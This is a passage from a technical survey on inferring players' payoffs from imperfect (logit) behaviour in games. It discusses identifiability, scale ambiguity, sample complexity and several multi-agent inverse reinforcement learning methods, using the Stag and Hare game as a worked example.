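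Choosing the wrong payoffs from the feasible set does harm when they are used to train new players. Freihaut and Ramponi measure this harm by the *Nash imitation gap*, the most that any player could gain in the true game by deviating from the learned behaviour. In the running example, suppose the new players learn from the second feasible game and settle on Stag and Hare. Both then receive 0, and the player who chose Hare could gain 3 by switching.

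The gap can be much larger in a game with many steps. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, two players choose once between two actions. Both receive 1 at every later step if their choices match and 0 if they don't. An observer who has only seen both choose the first action may recover a reward function that also gives 1 at every later step after a mismatch. New players trained on that function may mismatch, and each could then have gained about 1/(1 − γ) by matching, or 100 at γ = 0.99. Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any algorithm that returns a non-constant feasible reward. But their proof constructs only one harmful reward function, which an algorithm with a good rule for choosing among the feasible ones might avoid.

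Freihaut and Ramponi suggest, as one rule for future work, looking for rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. The true game has three Nash equilibria, so for two players who always choose Stag, an algorithm using this rule would have to return something like the first feasible game instead. That result would protect new players from mismatches but would misdescribe why the original players chose Stag.

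Another remedy is to require that the recovered payoffs fit all the equilibria of the true game. This works well in the running example. The equilibrium in which both players choose Hare shows that β is not negative, and the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses Stag a quarter of the time, shows that α is three times β. But two players who have settled on one equilibrium do not display the others, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. They credit Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with first pointing out the limits of observing a single Nash equilibrium. Fu and colleagues split the task of inferring several players' rewards into a single-agent problem for each player.

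### From log odds to payoff differences

In a soft equilibrium the players sometimes choose Hare and sometimes face a partner who does. Taking logarithms of the logit equations gives, for any two actions a and b of player i,

uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ) = τ log(pᵢ(a)/pᵢ(b)).

The right side contains only the temperature and observed frequencies. The left side is an average of the unknown payoffs, weighted by the observed frequencies of the other players' actions, so the equation is linear in the payoffs. In this respect, inferring payoffs from behaviour is easier than predicting behaviour from payoffs, which requires solving a system of non-linear equations.

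If Row chooses Stag with probability x and Column with probability y, Row's equation in the Stag and Hare game is

αy − β(1 − y) = τ log(x/(1 − x)),

and Column's is the same with x and y exchanged. Suppose that the observer knows that both players have the same α and β, that Row's temperature is 2 and that Column's is 1. With the true payoffs, Row then chooses Stag with probability 0.784 and Column with probability 0.894. The two equations are

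0.894α − 0.106β = 2.577,

0.784α − 0.216β = 2.136,

and their only solution is α = 3 and β = 1. If the observer has the frequencies only to two decimal places, as 0.78 and 0.89, the solution is still close, at 2.97 and 1.03.

The observer in this example needs to know both temperatures. An observer who wrongly believes that both are 1 would replace 2.577 with 1.289 and conclude that α is 0.48 and β is −8.15, which would make Stag appear to be the dominant action. Even when the observed frequencies are exact, attributing Row's extra mistakes to payoffs instead of noise changes the apparent type of game.

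### One equation for two unknowns

If both players have a temperature of 1, each chooses Stag with probability 0.941. Their equations are then identical, and the observer has a single equation for α and β:

0.941α − 0.059β = 2.762.

The three games below all satisfy it, so players would choose Stag equally often in each. The last column gives the probability that Row would choose Stag if Column always chose Hare.

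| Type of game | α | β | Row's Stag probability against certain Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination (true game) | 3 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Stag dominant | 2.87 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Anti-coordination | −1 | −62 | almost 1 |

The behaviour of one symmetric pair does not show whether the players want to coordinate. That behaviour determines α fairly well if β is moderate, because the partner nearly always chooses Stag. The payoffs against Hare matter in only 6% of rounds, so even a large change in β has little effect on behaviour.

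Freihaut and Ramponi simulated simple games and compared the rewards recovered from soft play with those recovered from Nash play. The rewards from soft play created no new pure equilibria and correlated more closely with the true rewards. Soft play does not always prevent new equilibria, however. The anti-coordination game in the table has two pure equilibria that the true game lacks. A limit on the size of payoffs would exclude this game, but not the one in which Stag is dominant.

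More varied behaviour would settle the question. Suppose Row also plays against a partner who is known to choose Stag half the time. Row then chooses Stag with probability 0.731, which gives a second equation, 0.5α − 0.5β = 1. Solving the two equations gives α = 3 and β = 1. Multiple soft equilibria make behaviour harder to predict, but observing more than one of them can help identify the payoffs in the same way. At τ = 0.25 the game has three, and two pairs of players who have settled in different ones provide two different equations.

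An observer who knows α and β exactly still does not know everything about the payoffs. Adding 5 to everything Row receives when Column chooses Hare changes neither number, because Row gets the extra 5 whatever Row does. As a result, an observer who sees only the frequencies of the two actions cannot tell whether the players have settled on the better or the worse equilibrium. In the game where Hare yields a sure 3 and both choosing Stag yields 4, players choose Hare exactly as often as players in the running example choose Stag, although this leaves them mostly in the worse of two equilibria.

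### More payoffs than equations

In a game where Row has m actions and Column has n, Row's log probability ratios give m − 1 independent equations and Column's give n − 1. A general-sum game has 2mn unknown payoffs. A zero-sum game has only mn, and both players' behaviour provides information about them, but there are still only m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs.

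Liao and colleagues close this gap for zero-sum games by assuming that the payoffs depend on a small number of features. The payoff Q(a, b) is a weighted sum of d known features of the two actions, and the observer has to find only the d weights, written θ. If two rival carriers choose routes, for example, the features might be the length of each route and the traffic it attracts. The log equations become

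Xθ = τℓ,

where the vector ℓ lists the log probability ratios, and the matrix X contains differences between the features of actions, averaged over what the other player does. Liao and colleagues prove that the behaviour determines the weights uniquely if and only if X has rank d, which means that no combination of features drops out of all the equations. The number of features can therefore be at most m + n − 2.

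To see what the rank condition requires, let Row keep the payoff structure of the running example while Column loses whatever Row gains. Row gets w if both choose Stag, v if both choose Hare, and 0 otherwise. There are two weights to find and two equations:

wy − v(1 − y) = τ log(x/(1 − x)),

v(1 − x) − wx = τ log(y/(1 − y)).

With w = 3, v = 1 and τ = 1, Row chooses Stag with probability 0.511 and Column with probability 0.261, and the equations have only one solution, w = 3 and v = 1. If w and v are equal, however, both players choose each action half the time. The two equations then imply only that w equals v, so their common value could be any size, including zero. Whether the rank condition holds therefore depends on how the players behave as well as on which features the observer has chosen.

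If there are more equations than features, the observer can also check the linear assumption, because generally no choice of weights will fit all the equations if the true payoffs depend on something the features omit. If there are exactly as many equations as features, the observer can find a perfect fit whether or not the assumption is true.

In practice the observer has N recorded rounds rather than exact probabilities. Liao and colleagues replace each probability with its observed frequency and choose the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors in the equations. If the rank condition holds, the total squared error in the recovered payoffs shrinks in proportion to 1/N and grows roughly with m² + n². If both players have twice as many actions, the observer needs about four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

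If the rank condition fails, infinitely many weight vectors θ fit the behaviour. Liao and colleagues estimate the whole feasible set by keeping every θ whose length is within a bound and whose squared error in the equations is below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the estimated set contains the feasible set with high probability. The *Hausdorff distance* between the two sets, which is the furthest that any point in either lies from the other, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

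An observer who needs a single answer could pick the shortest vector in the feasible set, which Liao and colleagues describe as one natural way to avoid instability. This choice has no connection with what the players want. For the symmetric pair in the Stag and Hare game, the shortest solution of the one available equation is α = 2.93 and β = −0.18, so the observer would report that Stag is dominant merely because a small negative β makes the vector slightly shorter.

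### Rewards that cancel over time

When play runs over many steps, there is a further ambiguity, which affects even a single agent. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives the reward in terms of the policy π and the value function V:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

An observer who knows the policy still doesn't know the value function. Freihaut and Ramponi credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with the finding that any choice of value function V gives a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal for the soft agent.

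Suppose that an agent is either at home or in the office and, at each step, stays or switches with equal probability. The simplest explanation is that all rewards are zero. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent would behave exactly the same if the reward were −9 for going to the office, 1 for each further step there, and 10 for going home. However long the agent stays, the discounted later rewards exactly cancel the −9. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such changes to the reward *potential shaping*.

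Shaped rewards predict behaviour correctly while the environment stays the same, but they lead to wrong predictions when it changes. If γ falls to 0.8, an agent with zero rewards still goes to the office half the time, but at τ = 1 an agent with the deposit rewards goes only 27% of the time, because the interest no longer makes up for the delay. Comparing environments can also remove the ambiguity. Cao and his colleagues showed that an observer who watches an agent with the same reward function in two environments can identify that function up to a constant, provided that the transitions or discount factors differ in the right way.

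In a Markov game, a change of opponent can play the part of a second environment. A player who faces an opponent with the policy ν has the average reward

Σ ν(b | s) r(s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions b. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can recover this average up to a constant by watching the player respond to two opponents, if the resulting transitions and discount factors satisfy a rank condition. The theorem also assumes that the average reward is the same against both opponents, which is restrictive. In the Stag and Hare game, Stag earns 0.75 on average against a partner who chooses it a quarter of the time and 2.7 against one who chooses it 90% of the time. The assumption suits games in which opponents matter mainly because they affect what happens next.

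To recover the reward for each pair of actions separately, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that it is *linearly separable*, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's. Two environments are again enough under this assumption, subject to further rank conditions. But under separable rewards, the opponent's action adds the same amount whatever the player does, so players in a one-shot game have no reason to take each other into account. The Stag and Hare game cannot be separable, because α would have to equal −β. Separability makes the rewards identifiable by ruling out the kind of interaction that distinguishes coordination from competition within a single step.

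Liao and colleagues extend their linear method to zero-sum Markov games by assuming that the action values Q, which include future value, are weighted sums of features. They estimate the weights from the log equations in all states together, then recover the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. Shaping changes Q by an amount that depends only on the state, which drops out of every log equation. The rank condition can therefore hold only if no weighting of the features produces such a change. The observer has excluded shaped rewards by choosing the features, without evidence from behaviour.

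### Stakes and precision

All the calculations so far assumed that the temperature was known. If it isn't, the observer faces a *scale ambiguity*, because doubling every payoff and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged. A careful player with little at stake behaves like a careless player with a lot at stake. In the log equations, Xθ = τℓ still holds if we multiply both θ and τ by the same number, so more data of the same kind cannot resolve the ambiguity.

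*Blind Inverse Game Theory* takes up this problem for zero-sum games with linear features. It contrasts the scale ambiguity, which multiplies the payoffs, with shaping, which adds something to them. To remove it, the paper assumes that the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖, equals a known constant C. Its main theorem states that the behaviour then determines both θ and τ if and only if two conditions hold:

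1. The matrix X has rank d.
2. At least one player does not choose uniformly at random.

The first condition implies the second. If both players chose uniformly, ℓ would be zero, so Xθ would be zero for a nonzero θ, and X could not have rank d. Both conditions fail, for example, in the equal-stakes version of the zero-sum game.

The paper's estimator works in three steps:

1. Solve the equations by least squares as if τ were 1. The solution approximates θ/τ.
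2. Divide C by the length of this solution to get the temperature.
3. Multiply the solution by the temperature to get the weights.

In the zero-sum game with w = 3 and v = 1, the first step gives (3, 1), which has length 3.16. An observer who knows that this is the true length gets a temperature of 1 and the correct payoffs. An observer who sets the length C to 1 gets a temperature of 0.316 and payoffs of 0.949 and 0.316. Both find that the match on Stag is worth three times as much as the match on Hare, but they disagree about every quantity that depends on the unit.

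Fixing the length of θ is harmless for comparing payoffs within one game, but it affects any estimate of how rational the players are. Suppose the same players return to the game with the stakes doubled and their temperature unchanged. An observer who sets C to 1 both times will find the same payoffs and half the temperature, and may conclude that the players have become more precise. The length of θ also depends on the units of the features, so measuring a route in kilometres rather than miles changes what a length of 1 means. In Markov games, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* fixes the length of the weights behind the long-run values Q, and an observer is even less likely to know that length in advance.

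A known payoff would also set the scale, and more reliably. If the observer in the zero-sum game knows that a match on Hare is worth one coin, the second entry of the first step's solution, (3, 1), must correspond to one coin. The temperature is then one coin, and a match on Stag is worth three coins.

The paper tests the estimator on simulated players. In one test, each player had ten actions, the payoffs depended on five features, the true temperature was 2 and the true length of θ was 1. The estimates used 10,000 samples in each of 50 trials:

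| Method | What the observer is told | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| *Blind Inverse Game Theory* | Length of θ is 1 (true) | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | τ = 2 (true) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | τ = 1 | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | τ = 4 | 1.045 |

The errors from assuming a wrong temperature τ are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves the estimated weights, an error of 0.5 for a weight vector θ of length 1, and assuming twice the true temperature doubles them, an error of 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* correctly reports that its estimator matches the method that is given the temperature, without any prior knowledge of τ. But its estimator is given the length of θ, which removes the scale ambiguity just as completely, so the comparison shows that either piece of information is enough.

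Other simulations confirm the predicted rate of learning, with errors in both θ and τ shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In Markov games with eight states, the errors shrank at about the same rate even when the observer estimated the transitions from the same data. When the observer assumed a length for θ between a tenth and ten times the true one, the relative sizes of the weights remained accurate, and the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length. The simulated players followed the logit rule exactly in all these tests, so the results describe the method's statistical behaviour but don't show whether real demonstrators err in this way.

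The scale ambiguity is worse if each player has its own temperature. In a general-sum game, one player's payoffs and temperature can both be doubled without changing the other's, so the observer needs a separate anchor for each player. In a zero-sum game with separate temperatures, one anchor would be enough for the shared payoffs, but the observer must also estimate the second temperature from the same m + n − 2 equations.

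### Learning from rare mistakes

Information about the sizes of payoff differences comes from mistakes, and near exact optimality there are hardly any. Consider a choice between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, with the temperature known. The observer estimates the payoff gap as τ times the log odds of the better action. If a mistake has probability p, the standard error of this estimate after N choices is approximately τ/√(Np(1 − p)). The number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.05 is then:

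| τ | Probability of a mistake | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2,000 |
| 0.42 | 0.085 | 910 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

A demonstrator is hard to learn from when it is very noisy, because the payoff gap barely affects its choices, or when it is very precise, because it almost never errs. The most informative temperature is about 0.42 times the gap, at which the demonstrator errs in about one choice in twelve. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* similarly shows that followers who respond by the logit rule reveal more about their payoffs than exactly optimal followers do.

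At τ = 0.1, a record of 1,000 choices will probably contain no mistakes. The observed log odds are then infinite, and so is the estimated gap. A common repair is to add half a count to each action, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × log(1000.5/0.5), or 0.76. But the estimate would be 0.76 for any gap large enough to prevent mistakes, whether 1 or 100. The observer can conclude that the gap is probably above 0.58, since a smaller one would have produced at least one mistake with a probability of more than 95%. At τ = 0.01 the corresponding bound is 0.058. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the bound, and the observer learns only what a Nash equilibrium would reveal, that the chosen action is at least as good as the other.

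Rare actions cause a second difficulty in games, because a player's payoffs against an action the other player rarely chooses have little influence on behaviour. When Column chooses Hare with probability 0.059, an error in the estimate of Row's average payoff becomes about 17 times larger if the observer attributes it to Row's payoff against Hare. At τ = 0.5, Column chooses Hare with probability 0.0025, and the error becomes about 400 times larger.

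Freihaut and Ramponi give a general bound on the number of samples needed in a two-player Markov game. They assume that every action of either player has probability at least Δ in every state. The observer can also request a sample of what happens after any pair of actions in any state, including pairs that the demonstrators would hardly ever choose. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε is of order

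γ²R²|S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²Δ⁴),

where R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions. The error here is the most that either player could gain by deviating, in the true entropy-regularised game, from the equilibrium of the recovered one.

The bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest probability, Δ, so halving Δ makes it 16 times higher. In the Stag and Hare equilibrium where both players mostly choose Stag, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of Hare from 0.059 to 0.0025. That change alone raises the bound by a factor of about 300,000. The power is so high because Freihaut and Ramponi's error bound for a single reward is divided by both the true and the estimated probability of the other player's action, which can make it as large as 1/Δ² times the original error. The required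 number of samples grows with the square of that factor.

This upper bound gives a number of samples that is enough for one procedure, which samples all states and pairs of actions equally often, but that procedure or another might need fewer. In the choice between two actions, the number needed at low temperatures grew only in proportion to τ²/p, the first power of the inverse probability. The fourth power in the bound may come from the method of proof or from the harder task of recovering payoffs against rare actions, and only a matching lower bound could decide between the two.

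Freihaut and Ramponi also prove a bound without Δ for demonstrators in a pure Nash equilibrium. Such demonstrators always take the same action in a given state, so the observer knows their policies after seeing each state once and needs the remaining samples only to learn the transitions. The feasible set that the observer can estimate from so few samples includes games in which Stag is dominant and games in which both players must avoid choosing Hare.

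## Learning rewards from imperfect demonstrations

The log equations give payoffs directly if the observer can estimate how often each action occurs in every state. In a large game, most states appear in the record once or never. Researchers therefore describe the reward by a formula or neural network with adjustable parameters ω, and look for the ω that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The probability of a trajectory is

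P(trajectory) = μ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × Π π^ω(aₜ | sₜ),

where π^ω is the players' joint policy in the soft equilibrium for the reward ω.

This policy usually has no closed formula, so every change to ω means solving the game again. Even to fit a single number, λ, to human driving, Pham and colleagues train their simulated drivers for 50,000 iterations at each of seven candidate values. A neural network has thousands of parameters, which a learning algorithm changes thousands of times. If the game has several soft equilibria, solving it doesn't determine the likelihood.

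An observer can avoid repeatedly solving for the equilibrium by taking the other players' behaviour from the recorded demonstrations. Alternatively, the observer can calculate how the equilibrium changes with ω, or assume only that each demonstrator's losses are limited.

### Taking the other players' actions as given

Yu and colleagues replace the likelihood with a *pseudolikelihood*, a product of conditional probabilities. For two players and one move, its logarithm is

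log p(a₁ | a₂) + log p(a₂ | a₁).

In a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, players respond to each other's actual actions, so p(a₁ | a₂) is proportional to exp(r₁(a₁, a₂)/τ). The observer can compute this conditional probability without solving for an equilibrium. In a Markov game, r₁ is replaced by an action value that includes later rewards and entropy. Once the others' behaviour is fixed, each player faces a single-agent problem, and the observer can fit the players' rewards separately.

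In the Stag and Hare game at τ = 1, players of this kind choose Stag 95.3% of the time when their partner has chosen Stag, and Hare 73.1% when their partner has chosen Hare. The log odds of these choices are 3 and 1, the true values of α and β. One symmetric pair is therefore enough to recover both values, whereas in the ordinary soft equilibrium such a pair gave only one equation for the two unknowns.

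The method depends on the players seeing each other's actions. Suppose they instead choose independently, each taking Stag with probability 0.941. A partner's choice then has no effect on how often a player takes Stag, and the observer estimates α as 2.76 and β as −2.76. These estimates describe a game in which Stag is dominant, although the players are in a coordination game.

In competitive games the method can fail even when the players do reply to each other. Suppose that in the matching-pennies game where Row gets 9 for matching on Left and 1 for matching on Right, the observer records the actions just after each of Column's revisions. At τ = 1, Row plays Top in only 36% of the records in which Column plays Left, because Column has just moved away from matches. The observer will estimate Row's payoffs for matching as −0.59 on Left and −1.41 on Right. More records of this kind would not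 correct the error.

Yu and colleagues report that, in simulations of mixed cooperative and competitive tasks, their learned rewards correlate highly with the true ones and their method imitates demonstrators better than the best earlier method. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) assumes instead that players respond to the probabilities of the others' actions. It applies the logit rule to a learned estimate of each action's expected return.

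### Taking the population from the record

In a mean field game, a player responds only to the population flow. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the flow once, before learning the reward. They estimate the share of the population in state s at time t as the fraction of the M observed trajectories that are in s at that time. With 100 trajectories and a true share of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

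They then keep this estimate fixed and maximise

average total reward of the demonstrations − log Z,

where Z adds up exp(total reward) over trajectories. As the paper's proof writes it, the sum runs over the M records themselves. A reward of zero everywhere would then be a maximum, because the objective is highest when all the recorded trajectories have the same total. The sum has to cover the trajectories that could have occurred, and the paper's algorithm estimates it by generating new ones.

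Chen and colleagues prove a consistency result under these conditions:

- the trajectories are independent and follow the same distribution;
- they come from a unique soft equilibrium of a reward function in the assumed family;
- the reward is differentiable in ω.

As M grows to infinity, the condition for a maximum of the simplified objective then has, with probability 1, a solution that also maximises the original objective. The theorem doesn't exclude other solutions. The original objective only approximates the likelihood, because it weights trajectories by exp(total reward). This weighting describes soft play exactly only if the environment is deterministic, as the example of the safe path and the shortcut showed. In a random environment, the reward that maximises the original objective may therefore differ from the true reward even with unlimited data.

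Fixing the flow also hides how the reward depends on the population. In the left-right game at τ = 1, 33.7% of players go left, and a player on the left loses 0.67 more than one on the right. A reward function with a constant penalty of 0.67 for going left, regardless of crowding, fits the demonstrations just as well. If the extra penalty of 1 on the left were removed, half the population would go left in the true game, but the reward function that ignores crowding predicts 58%.

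*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) also fixes the population at its observed distribution, in games that never end. It constrains the fitted policy to leave that distribution unchanged, so the policy and the observed population together form an equilibrium.

### Training a classifier

Even with the other players fixed, Z has too many terms to add up in a large game. Both Yu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use *adversarial* training, which alternates between two programs:

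1. A sampler acts in the game with its own policy q and generates trajectories.
2. A classifier learns to tell the sampler's actions from the demonstrator's. It must give the probability that action a in state s came from the demonstrator as exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + q(a | s)), and it learns the function f.
3. The sampler adjusts its policy to maximise the expected total of f − log q. This is f plus the entropy of its own policy, so the sampler solves a soft decision problem.

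If the demonstrator's policy is π, the best possible classifier gives the probability π/(π + q), which requires f = log π. For a soft demonstrator at τ = 1, log π(a | s) equals r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), the reward plus a shaping term. The method therefore builds f from two networks, one for the reward and one for the shaping term. Under suitable conditions, this separates the reward from the shaping term up to a constant.

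The reward can be recovered because the classifier must have a specific form. In generative adversarial imitation learning, an earlier method, the classifier can take any form. Once the sampler imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the classifier assigns a probability of 1/2 to every input and contains no information about rewards.

### The mean field experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks: investment in product quality, the spread of malware, virus infection, rock-paper-scissors and the left-right game. They computed a soft equilibrium from known rewards, sampled 50-step trajectories from it, and repeated each test ten times.

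They compared their method with two others. Population-level IRL treats the whole population as one agent and assumes that it maximises average reward. Mean Field IRL assumes a hard equilibrium and looks for a reward that separates the demonstrated equilibrium from the alternatives. The main measure is *policy deviation* (lower is better), the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the one derived from the learned reward, summed over all states and times.

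Under the original transition rules, the soft method came closest to the demonstrators on all five tasks when each method had the same number of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues then changed the transition rules and recomputed the demonstrators' equilibrium. In another test, they restored the original rules and lowered the demonstrators' entropy weight from 1 to 0.1 or 0. The table gives policy deviations for the soft method and the hard method, Mean Field IRL, each with 100 demonstrations.

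| Task | New rules: soft | New rules: hard | Weight 0.1: soft | Weight 0.1: hard | Weight 0: soft | Weight 0: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 7.09 | 8.40 | 9.71 | 9.36 |
| Left-right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

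The soft method has the lower deviation on every task when the demonstrators are soft, and the hard method does on every task when they are exactly optimal. Some gaps between the methods are small compared with the variation between runs. Based on the variances the paper reports, the investment gap under the new rules is nearly four standard errors, but the gap at weight 0.1 is only about one.

The soft model generated all the imperfect demonstrations, so the results show that a method works well when its assumptions about errors are correct, but not whether real errors are of this kind. The same limit applies to the demonstrators with an entropy weight of 0.1, which are equivalent to demonstrators with a weight of 1 and rewards ten times as large. Only the exactly optimal demonstrators lie outside the soft model, and the hard method did slightly better on them.

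The comparison under new rules also doesn't isolate the effect of the equilibrium concept. Chen and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage to its shaping term, which the other methods lack. They also derive each policy as a response to the true population flow under the new rules, so the test doesn't show whether the learned reward would predict how the population changes.

The paper's second measure, the difference in expected return, gives a less clear result. In the investment task under new rules, the demonstrators earn −35.87, the soft method's policy earns −35.19 and the hard method's earns −35.92. The paper marks −35.19 as best because it is the highest, but −35.92 is closer to the demonstrators' return. The same happens in the malware task.

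The investment task also includes a loss that no method could recover from the firms' behaviour. Each firm decides whether to pay 0.2 to improve its product's quality, which ranges from 0 to 9. At every step it earns 0.03 for each point of its own quality and loses 0.2 for each point of the market's average quality. A single firm is too small to change the average, so this loss is the same whatever the firm does and doesn't affect its choices.

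### Differentiating through the equilibrium

If the equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs, the observer can calculate the direction in which to adjust them. In the symmetric Stag and Hare game, the probability p of Stag satisfies

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(αp − β(1 − p))/τ)).

Differentiating both sides with respect to α and solving for the derivative gives

dp/dα = (p²(1 − p)/τ) / (1 − p(1 − p)(α + β)/τ).

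The numerator is the direct effect of α on one player. The denominator accounts for the partner's reaction, the player's reaction to that, and so on. At τ = 1, the direct effect is 0.053 and the total effect 0.068. An observer who sees Stag more often than the current estimate predicts can use the total effect to choose how much to raise α, then solve the game again and repeat. Each adjustment still requires solving for an equilibrium, but this avoids a blind search over payoffs.

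The calculation fails where the denominator is zero. In this game that happens at τ ≈ 0.279 and p ≈ 0.075, where the two equilibria with mostly Hare merge and disappear. A small change in the payoffs there can eliminate the equilibrium the observer was following.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues avoid this by restricting the cost matrix C to values that guarantee a unique soft equilibrium. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

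1. Solve for the equilibrium by minimising the squared errors in the logit equations.
2. Measure how far it is from the desired behaviour, for example by the KL divergence.
3. Calculate how this distance changes with each entry of C, using the implicit function theorem, which generalises the derivative above to many players and actions.
4. Adjust C to reduce the distance, then move it to the nearest matrix that meets the uniqueness condition and a limit on its size.

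The algorithm may stop at a local optimum. An observer who applies it to recorded behaviour instead of desired behaviour also assumes that the demonstrators' payoffs meet the uniqueness condition. The payoffs in the Stag and Hare game do not meet this condition.

Chen, Yu and colleagues apply the same approach to their soft-Bellman equilibrium. They adjust the rewards to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and observed state-action frequencies. Their test uses a game in which two predators chase a randomly moving prey on a 5 × 5 grid. The demonstrations are 100 six-step trajectories from a policy that a separate reinforcement-learning algorithm produced. The noise therefore did not come from the soft model, so the test is more demanding in this respect than the mean field experiments. Chen, Yu and colleagues treat these data as a stand-in for human behaviour and call for tests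 on human data.

The experiments compare the method with a baseline in which each player's reward does not depend on the other players. Over ten random starting points, the final squared distance was below 1 for the method, while the baseline's average was above 590. The method's KL divergence from the observed policies was at least a hundred times smaller than the baseline's.

The baseline's large error is weaker evidence that the players' interaction matters than it appears, because the baseline should be able to fit the data too. Any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is the soft policy, at τ = 1, of a player with the reward log π(a | s), whatever the other players do. The error must therefore come from the search procedure or from limits on the rewards. Both methods were also judged on the trajectories they were fitted to, and a good fit to behaviour doesn't establish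 that the recovered rewards are right.

### Limiting the loss instead of modelling the noise

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the logit rule in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They consider a single-agent decision problem with several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. For each demonstrator k, the observer specifies a bound εₖ on its loss, which is the best attainable average reward minus the demonstrator's own, with rewards discounted over time and rescaled. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which each demonstrator's loss is within its bound.

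To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions. A reward function r is then feasible if there are values v(s) such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − (average reward of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ for every k.

The first condition makes v at least as high as the best attainable value, so the second limits each demonstrator's loss. Both are linear in r and v, and standard software can search the set without finding an optimal policy for each candidate reward. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set cannot grow.

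Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require correct bounds. The first is useful if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second doesn't require a good demonstrator, but for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint must rule it out. That demonstrator's declared bound must also be nearly equal to its actual loss under some correct reward, so the observer has to know quite precisely how bad the demonstrator is.

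The constraints always allow a constant reward, under which nobody can make a mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be poor, such as acting at random.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to a goal. In the harder case, each demonstrator knew one portal and ignored the rest. These errors differ from logit noise, because a demonstrator who doesn't know a portal never uses it, however many steps it would save. They measured how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with loss bounds, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the final loss was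 0.002 with loss bounds and 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL.

A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others, so with all five demonstrators, most calls for any given tool were wrong. The score learned by maximum entropy IRL ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one in only 32% of comparisons, worse than chance, because the method gives higher scores to what demonstrators do often. With loss bounds, the correct solution ranked higher in 70% of comparisons on average.

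The experiments show that the logit rule can mislead badly when demonstrators share a systematic gap in their knowledge. They don't show that loss bounds are better in general, because the errors were chosen to suit the theory and the grid test fixed the rationality parameter at 1 for every demonstrator instead of estimating it.

Kim and colleagues don't treat games, but their idea also applies to them if the observer uses the other players' recorded behaviour. Suppose both players choose Stag with probability 0.941 and the observer knows only that neither loses more than 0.2 on average. The expected advantage of Stag over Hare then lies between −0.21 and 3.37. An observer who knows that the players follow the logit rule at τ = 1 can calculate that the advantage is 2.76. Waugh and colleagues had already applied losses of this kind to games in *Computational Rationalization* (2011). They combined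 maximum entropy with *regret*, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently, and obtained a simple gradient method.

The approaches differ in what the observer must supply:

| Approach | Assumed form of errors | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudolikelihood | Logit replies to the others' actual actions | Temperature; a record of every player's actions |
| Observed population flow | Soft policy given the flow | Entropy weight; a unique equilibrium; representative trajectories at every step |
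| Differentiation | Soft equilibrium | Temperature; transition probabilities; payoffs that guarantee a unique equilibrium |
| Loss bounds | None | A bound for each demonstrator; the scale of rewards; a poor baseline policy |

If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Loose bounds rule out very few rewards, but tightening them too far rules out the true one. A wrong temperature causes similar problems for the logit methods.

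### Studies of human drivers

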